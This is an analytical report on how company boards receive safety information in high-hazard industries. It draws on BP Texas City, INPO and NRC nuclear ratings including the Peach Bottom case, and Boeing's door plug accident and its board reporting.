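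Later accidents at the refineries are a more direct test of the panel's work, though a weak one. One of the five refineries the panel examined, in Toledo, Ohio, later had a fatal naphtha release and fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025), published for the twentieth anniversary of the Texas City explosion, draws a connection between the two accidents. But neither one fatal fire nor several years without one would show whether the reforms worked. The trend in losses of containment at each refinery, before and after 2007, would be much better evidence.

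### What the guidance asks of directors

Two sets of guidance now cover what BP's board had missed. The OECD published the first in 2012 for companies in all high-hazard industries. It addresses chief executives and directors together as "senior leaders", so a board has to work out which tasks belong to directors and which to managers.

The US Chemical Safety Board's (CSB) guidance for the boards of offshore oil and gas companies began as a recommendation from its Macondo investigation. The CSB asked the US Department of the Interior to have the guidance written. The department passed the request to its offshore safety bureau, which declined because it did not believe it had the legal authority. The CSB then wrote the guidance itself, partly to show that publishing voluntary advice does not require regulatory authority.

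The main items are as follows:

| Subject | OECD | CSB |
|---|---|---|
| Board routine | Put process safety on the agenda of every board meeting, make one director responsible for it, and adopt a governance policy | Appoint a board champion who raises it at every meeting, with monthly briefings and quarterly reviews |
| Expertise | Train leaders in process safety governance, keep them in post long enough to see the results of their decisions, and take expert advice on commercial projects | Have at least one director able to gather, assess and explain process safety information, and train the board |
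| Data | Obtain current indicators for each site and the whole company, near misses, audit results, and checks on contractors | Obtain leading and lagging indicators, real-time updates on incidents, and an account of the most significant risks |
| Contact with sites | Visit plants, take part in inspections, and open direct routes for bad news from the shop floor | Make routine personal visits that emphasise process safety |
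| Culture | Measure the health of the safety culture and apply the same standards worldwide | Commission regular assessments of whether staff report incidents and whether procedures match the real work |
| Risk and money | Take a personal part in judging the risks of budget cuts, and check reorganisations, acquisitions and incentive schemes | Consider inherently safer designs and a target such as making risk "as low as reasonably practicable" |
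| Follow-up | Have an improvement plan for every part of the company and take responsibility for completing corrective actions | Make sure that managers investigate incidents and near misses, record corrective actions, and run an audit system |
| Emergencies | Plan and provide resources for a range of accidents, including the credible worst case | Have a safety management system that limits the effects of failures as well as preventing them |
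| Publication | Publish process safety performance and share lessons with other companies | Report indicators, major hazards and areas for improvement to shareholders, and share lessons across industries |

The guidance in the table is voluntary, but the law may require some of the activities it lists. American regulations, for example, require companies to audit process safety at least every three years at plants handling highly hazardous chemicals. Texas City had such audits in 2001 and 2004, and the results went to the refinery's head, its safety departments and its process safety committee. A board that follows the OECD's advice would also review the main findings and follow up the corrective actions. The OECD also warns that many countries place specific legal duties on boards.

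Several items match failures at BP. If directors had taken part in assessing the 25% budget cut for 2005, someone would have had to explain to them what the refinery could no longer repair. A direct route from the shop floor might have brought them the culture survey, in which consultants reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". A rule that the board must see each site's indicators would have made it harder for a company-wide report to obscure Texas City's results.

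Other items are harder to put into practice. The CSB asks for monthly safety briefings at board meetings, but most large companies' boards do not meet every month. They would have to meet more often or give the work to a committee or the champion. Real-time updates could also overwhelm part-time directors unless the board limited them, for example to Tier 1 releases and near misses in which a single remaining safeguard prevented a disaster.

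Many energy companies have a board committee for environment, health and safety that can review process safety data. The American Petroleum Institute's tiers give these committees a standard way to count serious releases, which BP's directors did not have in 2004. But BP did have a committee, so outsiders can infer little about the quality of a board's information from knowing that it has one. To judge that quality, shareholders would need to know which indicators the committee receives, whether they cover individual sites, and who besides management supplies them.

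### When expertise and dashboards become a formality

A sceptic might expect board monitoring of process safety to become a formality. A board can recruit a retired refinery manager, add a page of green and amber safety ratings to its papers, and spend only ten minutes discussing it. The other directors may then leave safety to the expert, who knows the industry but reads the same summaries as they do.

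Texas City gives this worry some support, because the refinery had many completed but unreliable forms. Staff had marked the analysis of where to put the trailers as complete, although nobody had done a significant analysis of the hazard. They had also marked an outdated start-up procedure as current and recorded that the tower could not credibly overfill. Auditors from other BP sites spent only a week on each process safety audit and concentrated on management systems instead of checking what workers did. A dashboard based on these forms and audits would have given the board unjustified reassurance.

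The OECD's self-assessment has a similar weakness, because a leader who doesn't know that a safeguard has failed will give an honest but wrong answer. Leaders score themselves on each question: one means "yes, and I can easily demonstrate this", two means uncertain, and three means a gap. BP's leaders could have scored well on several questions in 2004, since they visited plants, had a safety policy and received audits.

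Some records at Texas City showed problems months before the explosion. By the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only 33% of the actions arising from its process safety incident investigations. An industry comparison ranked it 79th out of 82 American refineries for the share of time its equipment was available to run. A director who had run a refinery would probably have asked about these figures if they had been in the board's papers. Leaving process safety data out of the board's reports did more harm in this case than a perfunctory discussion of the data would have done.

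Directors can make monitoring less likely to become a formality by carrying out the spot checks and site visits that British inspectors recommend, ideally with an outside expert. They can also look for cases where a bad indicator changed a decision about a budget, a start-up date or a bonus, for example. At Texas City in early 2005, by contrast, the vice-president for refining raised the refinery's bonus scores after a year with three deaths.

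## Outside ratings of nuclear plants and how they reach the board

Managers of American nuclear plants choose their own indicators and report on them to the board, as BP's managers did at Texas City, but outsiders also rate the plants. These outsiders choose the measures and compare each plant with similar plants, so managers can't improve a rating by choosing more flattering indicators.

Comparing a plant with the rest of its industry can show how serious a figure is. In March and April 1987, the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had about 150 incidents a month in which radioactive material got onto someone's skin or clothes. The Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO), which operated the plant, included the trend in a report for its chief operating officer, John Austin, without explaining its significance. Evaluators from INPO, the nuclear companies' own institute, pointed out that the industry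 median was 130 incidents per reactor a year. Peach Bottom, which had two reactors, had averaged about 150 per reactor in those two months.

The evaluators found other problems with PECO's figures. One graph compared the volume of radioactive waste that Peach Bottom shipped with the volume that other plants generated, which made Peach Bottom look better because it was storing much of its waste on site. PECO also counted safety recommendations as closed once managers had assigned them to someone. INPO reopened 25 closed recommendations at Peach Bottom because the actions taken had not solved the problems. These criticisms appear in the papers that Austin (1988) later sent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

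### How INPO rates a plant

American nuclear companies set up INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that operates a US nuclear plant is a member. Members pay for INPO and their executives make up its board, so INPO is independent of the company it evaluates but not of the industry. The members still have a reason to want strict evaluations, because an accident at one plant would harm them all.

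INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how an evaluation works. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people visits the plant. The team includes INPO's own staff, experienced reactor operators, specialists from other companies and from the plant's owner, and a senior industry executive as an adviser. They study the plant's data before they arrive, then watch people at work in operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training. They observe operators in a control room simulator and, when the timing allows, a start-up, a shutdown or a refuelling. They also judge how well managers lead the plant and whether staff put safety first.

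INPO has since tried a different format at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota. The full team spent one week on site and a second in Atlanta reviewing material and starting its report. A smaller team then went back to check the findings, according to Utilities Service Alliance's *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019).

The team compares what it sees with written objectives that INPO and the industry develop together and that often go beyond the NRC's rules. INPO then rates the whole plant from 1 (excellent) to 5, using judgement rather than a formula. Under the definitions INPO used in 1987, a plant in category 3 met the industry's high standards but needed improvement in a number of areas. A plant in category 5 fell below the acceptable standard, with a measurably smaller margin of safety. By 2007, INPO had not given a 5 for more than a decade.

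INPO tells the chief executive the rating privately at an exit meeting. Evaluators may add subjective comments about problems that have not yet affected results. These comments would be hard to prove and awkward to publish. The company also gets a written report and must respond with corrective actions. The next evaluation team checks whether those actions worked.

A board that sees only the rating can misread it, because INPO's standards have risen. The number of plants in the top two categories stayed roughly constant while the industry improved. A plant that performs as it did ten years ago could therefore get a worse rating today.

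About every six years, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) carries out a peer review in place of INPO's evaluation. The industry formed WANO after the Chernobyl accident to share lessons and good practice, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Its reviewers use a similar method, but some come from other countries.

INPO and its members keep evaluation reports confidential, and a company may not share its report with outsiders, with two main exceptions. INPO encourages plants to let NRC staff read the results on site. Companies insured through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's collective insurer, have also told INPO to make their reports available to NEIL, which checks them for anything that could affect whether it can insure a plant. INPO can also suspend a member that refuses to improve,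 which would limit the company's ability to get insurance. It had not suspended any member by 2007, and it gives no example of an evaluation that changed a plant's cover or premium. The threat may still matter to a board, since few directors would want their company to own a reactor without insurance.

### The INPO index

Directors may also see the INPO index, a composite score out of 100 that is easy to confuse with the rating. Calculating the index doesn't require a plant visit, because it combines figures that plants report under common definitions. These include the share of possible output produced, unplanned automatic shutdowns, the readiness of emergency systems, workers' radiation doses and injuries, the condition of the fuel, and water chemistry. Each measure can earn a set number of points. According to a letter from INPO to the NRC, the industry began to agree on such measures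 in 1980 so that managers could set goals and compete with other plants.

Companies often describe their position on the index by quartile. With 95 reactors, each quartile contains about 24. Suppose a reactor scores 90 two years in a row. If 30 others score higher in the first year and 75 in the second, it drops from the second quartile to the bottom one. It would be accurate to say either that the plant's performance was steady or that it had fallen behind most of the industry. Directors need to see the score, the quartile boundaries and the measures that changed.

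The index mostly records results, while the rating also covers behaviour that may lead to worse results later. If an operator falls asleep during a quiet night, the index may not change. Evaluators might notice weak supervision in the control room, but they visit only every couple of years and the staff know when they are coming.

### Green, white, yellow and red

The NRC publishes its assessments, so directors can look up their own plant without asking management. Its Reactor Oversight Process, in use since 2000, divides reactor safety, radiation safety and safeguards into seven "cornerstones", as the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* explains. The agency uses both performance indicators and inspection findings. Companies calculate the indicators from their own data and have a legal duty to report them accurately to the NRC. NRC inspectors,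 including two resident inspectors at each operating plant, produce the findings.

Indicators and findings both get a colour. The table shows the thresholds for one indicator, unplanned shutdowns, and for findings where the NRC can estimate the effect on the risk of damage to the reactor core.

| Colour | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage because of the problem |
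|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 or fewer | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | More than 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | More than 6 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 25 | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The green band is so wide that a plant can go from no unplanned shutdowns to three in 7,000 hours, a noticeable decline, and its indicator will stay green. The NRC put 90 of the 95 reactors in its top performance category for 2025 and the other five in the next one, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. These results are reassuring about the industry, but a director learns little about one plant from its place among the 90. The INPO index has the opposite bias, because a quarter of plants are always in the bottom quartile, however safe they are.

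The NRC has recently cut back its inspections. The NRC's staff noted in their review that the ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to find improvements in its oversight, and that an executive order of May 2025 told it to reduce unnecessary burdens. In 2025 the staff guided inspectors to check the minimum number of samples under each procedure, where they had previously aimed for a number between the minimum and the maximum, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The commissioners approved further changes on 25 March 2026 (Herrera, *Staff Requirements*, 2026).

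These changes, together with those made in 2025 and others proposed for security, will reduce routine "baseline" inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. One engineering inspection, which takes a team 175 hours, will happen every three years instead of every year, according to the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. The agency has also changed how inspectors decide whether a problem is a finding. They now apply numerical thresholds early in the screening, and lower-risk issues may drop out sooner, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

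The agency argues that plants have improved and that some inspections took many hours but found very little. One NRC commissioner cited declines in unplanned shutdowns and in findings worse than green. These trends are reasonable evidence about the years before the cuts. But the NRC was already having trouble with its existing programme. In a review of the agency's own performance in 2025, Aird (2026) reported a red rating for completion of baseline inspections.

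The changes make it harder for a board to compare findings from before and after 2025. If findings fell in proportion to inspection hours, a plant that used to get ten a year would now get about six, even if its safety had not improved. The actual drop should be smaller if the NRC has cut the least productive inspections, but the new screening thresholds could reduce the count further. Directors who see fewer findings should ask how many hours the inspectors spent at the plant.

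### The company's own review board

Nuclear companies also have a nuclear safety review board, sometimes called an off-site review committee, which is an expert panel separate from the board of directors. Its members are usually senior nuclear specialists, some from outside the company, who visit the plant periodically and advise its top managers. A director with no nuclear background can ask them whether a drop from one INPO category to the next is serious, or which green indicator worries them most. But directors benefit only if they meet the panel themselves or read its reports in full. If the panel reports to the chief nuclear officer, its bad news reaches directors through the same managers as the rest of their information.

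Some companies' operating licences have required them to keep such a committee. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, proposed removing that requirement and scaling the committee to what INPO's objectives for independent oversight require. NEI's *EB 16-23* presents this as a more efficient way to get an accurate picture of a plant. The change would also make the committee less independent of INPO, because INPO's objectives would determine how much checking the company did for itself.

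### Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered PECO to shut down Peach Bottom after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. PECO's investigators then interviewed staff and contractors. Some alleged that operators had played video games and fought with rubber bands in the control room, and at least one described a time when everyone there was asleep.

INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter of 11 January 1988 to a committee of PECO's non-executive directors. In January 1985, INPO had told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, that managers throughout the plant were unwilling to enforce standards. A year later, it put Peach Bottom in category 5. INPO had evaluated 44 plants since its previous visit there and had rated only three others so low. At its next evaluation, in autumn 1986, INPO found some improvement and raised the plant to category 4. The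 shutdown followed less than five months later, and in October 1987 INPO rated the plant 5 again.

Everett was also chairman of PECO's board, so at least one director knew about the ratings from the start. The NRC's warnings went to him too. In June 1986, the NRC fined PECO $200,000 for a series of operator errors, and its most senior official wrote to Everett about the complacency behind them. The NRC's chairman met him privately that November. PECO's directors had two independent outside bodies watching the plant, but both reported to Everett.

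Pate's chronology dates the first briefing of other directors to 28 August 1987, five months after the shutdown, when their special committee asked for one. Everett may have told his colleagues about the ratings earlier, but neither Pate's letter nor PECO's reply shows whether he did.

PECO's executives disputed Pate's view of their attitude more than his findings. In January 1986, Everett wrote that Pate had misread the company's response. He accepted that the management of Peach Bottom needed significant improvement, and said PECO had challenged some findings only to help INPO improve its inspections. In his 1988 reply, Austin wrote that PECO had tackled the problems aggressively since 1984 and that progress had seemed evident by the spring of 1986. He said senior managers accepted full responsibility for the failure of these efforts.

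One disagreement shows how hard it would have been for directors to rely on management's account. In September 1987, Austin told Pate that consultants had found the problems were specific to Peach Bottom and did not stem from head office. The next day, the consultants' president told Pate the opposite and said he had made this clear to PECO's leaders weeks earlier. Pate took the episode as a sign that PECO's executives could not or would not face the problems in their own organisation, though he did not accuse either man of dishonesty.

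Pate concluded that PECO had received "more than ample" warning. He was right that PECO had been warned about weak supervision, but the ratings would have been an uncertain guide for a director who saw only them. They improved just before the worst news, and INPO defined a category 4 plant as "generally" in keeping with the industry's high standards. Nothing in Pate's account suggests that his evaluators had discovered the operators sleeping. Engineers from General Electric, whom PECO had hired to make the operators more professional, reported it to the NRC after they told managers and nothing changed.

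### How INPO began to address directors

In September 1987, the trade newsletter *Inside N.R.C.* asked INPO about Peach Bottom. A spokeswoman declined to comment on INPO's findings and said it dealt with troubled plants directly. INPO sent PECO a rating the following month with a note in which it "strongly urged" every chief executive to pass the information to the board or a board committee. The note refers to a commitment INPO had made in response to an earlier industry report, so the change did not begin with Pate's letter and may not have been due to Peach Bottom alone.

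In January 1988, Pate went further and asked for every PECO director to receive his letter and its attachments. He offered to meet the full board, and asked PECO to give copies to the plant's co-owners, NEIL and the NRC's leaders. The letter became public, and Austin resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. In a letter from the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1988), a commissioner wrote that INPO had requested public disclosure. But Pate's letter was marked private and confidential, and he asked only for copies to go to the people and organisations he named.

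By 2007, INPO had a written procedure for companies that resisted its advice or kept performing badly. INPO's chief executive would approach the company's chief executive first and then, if necessary, its board. But INPO still delivered ordinary ratings privately to the company's chief executive, and the board depended on the chief executive to pass them on. This weakness matters in the later dispute at Energy Northwest.

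### Who should see the rating

INPO's supporters can make a good case for keeping ratings from the public. Evaluators can be blunt about a plant's managers if they know their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and staff may be more willing to admit mistakes to visitors from another company. INPO also cites the fall in automatic shutdowns, from six a year at the typical plant in the early 1980s to none at most plants by 2007. This improvement does not show that confidentiality was necessary, because the NRC was inspecting the same plants and publishing its conclusions during those years.

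The NRC's experience with public scores suggests what the industry fears. Before it adopted colours, the agency scored plants from 1 to 3 in several areas. *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (Taylor, 1996) reports that when the agency asked for comments on the programme, it got 22 replies, 21 from companies that ran plants and one from NEI. More than half criticised the scores, complaining that investors, state officials and the press treated a 3 as a failing grade, although the NRC defined it as acceptable. One company thought that people focused on the number and neglected the substance of the report. The NRC had heard such complaints for over seven years and had decided each time that the benefits of scores outweighed the harm.

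These replies are good evidence that companies dislike public scores, but weak evidence that publishing them makes anyone less candid with inspectors. Nobody from the public or a campaign group replied, so the survey is missing the people who might have found the scores useful.

When a company says that its board knew about a plant's problems, shareholders and neighbours cannot compare that statement with the plant's confidential rating, and they may not even know that the rating has changed. There are a few exceptions. Some evaluations from the early 1980s are in the NRC's public library after a freedom of information request, according to a catalogue entry (NRC, 2020). Peach Bottom is another exception, and outsiders can examine what its executives knew only because Pate's letter and its attachments became public.

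The case for secrecy is much weaker for directors. INPO's rule forbids a company to circulate the report outside its own organisation, and the board is part of that organisation. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* lists the board of directors first among the people to whom safety culture applies. Giving directors the full report would not expose evaluators to the press or investors, though it would increase the risk of a leak. A company could also state publicly each year that all its directors had received the latest rating and report, and when. Outsiders still wouldn't know the rating, but investigators could check the statement after an accident.

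## Safety reporting to boards in aviation

Airlines and aircraft manufacturers rely heavily on safety systems they run themselves. US airlines must have a safety management system, a formal arrangement for finding hazards, controlling them, measuring the results and reporting them. Existing aircraft manufacturers must have one by May 2027. The rules specify which executive must review the results but let each company decide whether its directors see them.

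### How incidents become indicators

Suppose an airline makes 100,000 landings a year. Its pilots should abandon a landing if the aircraft is still too high or too fast shortly before touchdown, because it could run off the end of the runway. Software that reads the recorded flight data finds 2,000 of these unstable approaches. Pilots abandoned only 100 of them and filed reports on 150. Auditors also find that instructors rarely make pilots practise abandoning a landing.

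The safety department can turn this information into indicators. Two per cent of approaches are unstable, pilots continue 95% of those to a landing, and they report 7.5% of them. If the airline's objective is to keep unstable approaches below 1%, it has a problem to investigate. An analyst finds that half of the unstable approaches happen at one airport, and pilots explain in their reports that controllers there keep arriving aircraft too high. The airline assesses the risk, changes its procedure for that airport and watches whether the rate falls.

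Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Safety Management Systems*, 2015, as amended) requires companies to collect data by monitoring operations, auditing them, and investigating incidents and possible breaches of the rules. They must also have a confidential system for employees to report hazards without fear of reprisal. They must analyse the data, compare their performance with their own safety objectives and correct any shortfall.

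Part 5 does not prescribe indicators or thresholds. One airline could set an objective of 1% for unstable approaches and another 3%, and both could comply. A director who hears that the company "met its safety objectives" therefore needs to know who set them and how demanding they are.

### Where the duty to report ends

Each company must name an accountable executive, who has final authority over its operations and controls their funding and staffing. The accountable executive must regularly review safety performance and order action when it is substandard. Other managers must report to this person on how well the safety management system is working. In guidance issued in June 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026) describes the accountable executive as "ultimately responsible for the company's safety performance".

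Part 5 does not mention a board of directors, so a company could comply with every provision even if its non-executive directors received no safety indicators. If the accountable executive also sits on the board, one director will have the information, but this may do little to help the others, as happened at Peach Bottom and Texas City.

Some outsiders have stronger rights to information than directors do. Manufacturers must send the FAA a summary of confidential employee reports every six months, according to the eCFR text. A company that finds a hazard must also notify any outside business that contributes to the safety of the company's products or services and could help address the hazard.

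There is a reasonable case for making one executive accountable, because someone who controls the budget can act immediately on a poor safety indicator and can't blame a committee for delays. But the indicators also measure that executive's performance, and the rules don't require anyone to show them to the people who could dismiss him or her.

Until 2024, the FAA required only airlines to have safety management systems, as its *SMS Final Rule* explains. Boeing already had a voluntary system, which the FAA accepted in December 2020. Boeing's formal commitments to inform its directors about safety came from a settlement with shareholders.

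### What Boeing's directors received

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 2021 the court let the case proceed because it found that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular safety reporting, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). Boeing settled in November 2021.

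A later opinion, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), describes the reporting system that followed. On 13 August 2026, the judge dismissed a second shareholder lawsuit without a trial, relying on the shareholders' allegations and Boeing's board papers. The opinion is therefore good evidence of what the directors received, but weaker evidence of what they understood or did.

After the crashes, Boeing had created an Aerospace Safety Committee, made up of independent directors with experience in engineering, manufacturing, aviation or safety. The settlement set requirements for reporting to the committee and the full board. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The order of the court exhibits suggests that about 15 of those meetings took place in the two years before the door plug accident and eight in the seven months after it. Managers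 gave the committee four kinds of report:

| Report | Contents |
|---|---|
| Risk register | Measures and remedies for safety and quality risks, including poor record-keeping and debris left inside aircraft |
| In-service safety | Recent incidents involving Boeing aircraft, their likely causes and the company's response |
| Safety management system implementation | Progress in setting up the system, including Speak Up, a channel for employees' safety concerns |
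| Special attention | Other matters the committee needed to consider, such as how much faulty work staff had to redo |

The full board met at least every two months and discussed aircraft safety each time. Its audit committee also received a yearly report on compliance risks. After the Texas City explosion, investigators told BP's board to set up a similar system, with expert directors, regular indicators and a channel for employees' reports.

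Boeing aimed to tell the board or the safety committee about significant incidents and regulatory actions within 24 hours of learning of them, "or as soon as reasonably practicable". Directors could therefore hear quickly about an engine failure, but the deadline did not help uncover a manufacturing fault that no one had noticed.

### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel separated from the side of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 at about 14,830 feet as the aircraft climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some versions of the aircraft have an emergency exit. A flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

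The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, found that the four bolts meant to stop the door plug from sliding upwards were missing before Boeing delivered the aircraft. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the plug had crept upwards by fractions of an inch during earlier flights.

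The bolts went missing at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, in September 2023. Workers needed to open the door plug to reach damaged rivets beside it. On 17 September, someone wrote in the factory's message log that if the job needed a removal, a removal record had to be written first. By the next morning, somebody had opened the plug without a record. The door team member who usually did this rare job was on leave.

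Someone closed the plug again on the evening of 19 September. A photograph a worker sent at about 6:39 p.m. shows three empty bolt positions, and the fourth is out of sight. No one who gave evidence to the NTSB said they knew who had opened or closed the plug.

A removal record cancels any earlier quality approval for a part and lists the work and signatures needed to restore that approval. Without the record, nothing in Boeing's system prompted an inspector to check the plug again. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called this reliance on one person's paperwork a "single point of failure", according to WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols*.

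### Which measures could have revealed the weakness?

Counting removal records would not have helped. After the accident, a search of Boeing's production system found 62 documented cases since 2018 in which workers had opened or removed a door plug, and all 62 had the right paperwork. The search could not find openings that no one had documented, so it could not show how often workers skipped the paperwork.

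There was much better evidence that the procedure itself was failing. Boeing's instruction for removing parts was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases in which staff needed a record. The NTSB found warnings about it from several sources:

- Boeing made substantial revisions to the instruction 11 times between 2013 and 2023.
- The instruction came up in 16 regulatory compliance issues between 2018 and 2023. Boeing disclosed nine of them and the FAA raised seven.
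- Internal audits repeatedly found unauthorised removals and poor control of parts, including on the 737 line in 2021 and 2022.
- Employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about the instruction between January 2019 and April 2024.
- Boeing sent staff 12 quality alerts about it between 2020 and 2023.

Each source could look unremarkable by itself. Thirty-five reports in 64 months, for example, is about one every two months for a very large company. A more useful indicator would have combined the sources and counted how often a problem with the same procedure came back after managers had tried to correct it. Directors could then have seen that the corrections weren't working.

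Without figures for Boeing's thousands of other instructions, a director could not tell whether 16 compliance issues was a lot. But picking out this instruction did not require hindsight, because Boeing's own managers had done so before the accident. In June 2023 they began a formal risk assessment called "Removals", partly because of recurring problems. On 24 July they reminded all employees of the documentation rules. Eight weeks later someone opened the door plug without a record, and the assessment was still unfinished in January 2024.

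It is less clear how much of this reached the directors. The compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned FAA investigations and formal compliance actions. The shareholders alleged that these were red flags about removal records, meaning warnings serious enough to require the board to act. Zurn rejected this argument because the shareholders had not shown that directors knew what those FAA actions were about.

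The directors did hear about a related problem that Boeing called stamping noncompliance, in which an employee wrongly certifies that a manufacturing step is complete. According to the 2023 compliance report, the problem had been steady since 2021 despite new training and other remedies. The shareholders saw this as another red flag, but the judge saw it as a risk that managers were actively addressing. Either way, a director could have asked which other production records were unreliable.

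The board also received reports that the workforce was new and inexperienced, and that rework had increased. Rework creates more occasions to disturb finished parts, and inexperienced workers are less likely to know when they need a removal record. Together with the stamping problem, these facts were signs of the weakness that caused the accident. Yet Boeing's senior vice-president for quality told the NTSB that she was not aware of any risk assessment of the workforce changes.

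The most direct test would have been to inspect aircraft for disturbed parts, then check whether each part had a removal record. Even this test could miss rare jobs. Workers at Renton opened plugs on only five aircraft in 2023 up to and including the one in the accident. If inspectors had checked a random 5% of aircraft, they would have had about a 23% chance of including at least one of those five (1 − 0.95⁵). They would have done better to select unusual jobs, which the factory's message log could have helped them find.

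### When employees file fewer reports

On 7 December 2023, four weeks before the accident, managers told the Aerospace Safety Committee that employees had filed fewer Speak Up reports that year than in 2022. Like a rise in near-miss reports, this fall could have been good news or bad, because the number depends on two things that directors can't observe directly:

reports = concerns that employees have × share of those concerns that they report

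Suppose employees at a factory have 1,000 safety concerns in a year and report 30% of them, or 300. The next year they file only 240 reports. They may have had 800 concerns and reported the same share, or had 1,200 and reported only 20%. The 20% fall in reports is therefore consistent with either 20% fewer concerns or 20% more.

Other measures at Boeing provide little evidence that problems had become rarer. Stamping noncompliance had not improved, and a June 2023 report showed rework rising. These measures cover only some of what employees might report, so they can't show whether problems had become rarer overall.

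The NTSB's interviews with production staff are also inconclusive. Most said they were comfortable taking concerns to their managers, and few had ever used the formal channels. Some doubted that a report would achieve anything or worried that it would reflect badly on them. One manager feared reprisals, and a team leader did not believe that reports were really anonymous. But these interviews took place after the accident, while Boeing was trying to find out who had opened the plug, so people may have been more afraid than in 2023. Some reports may also be missing because employees took their concerns to a manager instead.

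Directors can narrow down the possibilities by asking for the number of reports per 1,000 employees, the share that are anonymous and how long managers take to resolve them. An independent count of the same events would help even more. At the invented airline, if pilots' reports fell from 150 to 100 while the flight data still showed 2,000 unstable approaches, the pilots would be reporting fewer of them. A factory has no flight recorder, but inspectors could check how many of the defects they find had already been reported by employees.

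### The expert panel and the six measures

In February 2024, an expert panel that the FAA had convened under a 2020 law published its review of Boeing. The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Employees also questioned whether the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. The FAA's head said the findings would inform any further steps to tighten oversight, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Boeing Hit by Damning Report Faulting Safety Procedures*.

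The NTSB later found similar confusion in the factory. It interviewed 15 production workers, inspectors and front-line managers, including some from a supplier, and none could explain what a safety management system was. Most thought "safety culture" meant preventing injuries at work, the same misunderstanding that had misled BP's managers. Boeing's directors had been receiving regular reports on how the company was implementing the system. Those reports could have described new procedures and training accurately without revealing that people on the production line didn't understand them.

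Boeing had not yet fully extended its voluntary safety management system to the 737 line. In *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, the NTSB called the system inadequate in the two years before the accident and criticised the lack of formal FAA oversight. An inspector general's report, *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024), found that the FAA had not assessed the system's effectiveness. Boeing's directors therefore had no outside assessment of the system to compare with management's account, unlike nuclear directors who see INPO reports.

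After the accident, the FAA required Boeing to produce a plan for improving safety and quality. Boeing chose six production measures from the many that it already monitored and worked with the FAA to focus them more on risk:

- the share of employees who are proficient in core skills
- hours spent redoing faulty work from suppliers and Boeing's own parts factories
- shortages of parts
- hours of rework per aircraft in final assembly
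- unfinished jobs on aircraft leaving the factory
- quality failures per aircraft shortly before delivery.

Senior FAA officials planned to meet Boeing every week to review its metrics and progress. The agency had limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month. China Daily (2025) reported that in June 2025 the agency was still refusing to lift the limit until it was confident that Boeing could maintain safety and quality at a higher rate. The limit therefore gave Boeing a strong commercial reason to improve.

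By July 2026, Boeing was increasing production and reporting progress. Its *Strengthening Safety & Quality* reports that unfinished work on 737s leaving the factory had fallen by 50% since March 2024, and that defects in 737 fuselage assembly were 40% lower on average than in 2025. These are the company's own figures. Boeing does not publish the current value of any of the six measures or the thresholds that trigger action, so outsiders cannot tell how close any measure is to its threshold.

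The six measures cover conditions that make a mistake like the one at Renton more likely, such as inexperience and rework. None of them counts parts that someone disturbed without recording it. The proficiency measure could also miss the problem, because opening a door plug was a rare task that few people on the door team had ever done.

Boeing has also halved the length of its removal instruction and begun random audits of "documented removals in high frequency areas". Those audits would probably have missed the accident aircraft, because nobody documented the removal of its door plug and door plugs are rarely opened. A design change looks more promising. Boeing and its fuselage supplier have developed devices that would hold the plug in place without the bolts and prevent workers from fitting the interior panel unless the devices were engaged. In May 2025, Boeing expected to start building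 them into new aircraft in 2026, once they were certified.

The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* also recommends that the FAA convene an independent panel for a new review of the safety culture of Boeing's commercial aircraft division. Directors could use such a review to learn whether employees were reporting less because they had fewer concerns or because they were afraid to speak.

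### What the airline could see

Alaska Airlines had been flying the aircraft for about three months, but its safety data contained no clear warning of the missing door plug bolts. A warning light for the cabin pressure system had come on four times since delivery. The NTSB concluded that intermittent microchip failures were the likely cause and found no evidence of a link to the plug. Pilots also could not readily have seen during a routine walk around the aircraft that the plug had moved.

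An Alaska director who had received all those warnings would therefore have learned about a different fault. The airline relied on Boeing's inspections much as Boeing's directors relied on the manufacturer's managers.

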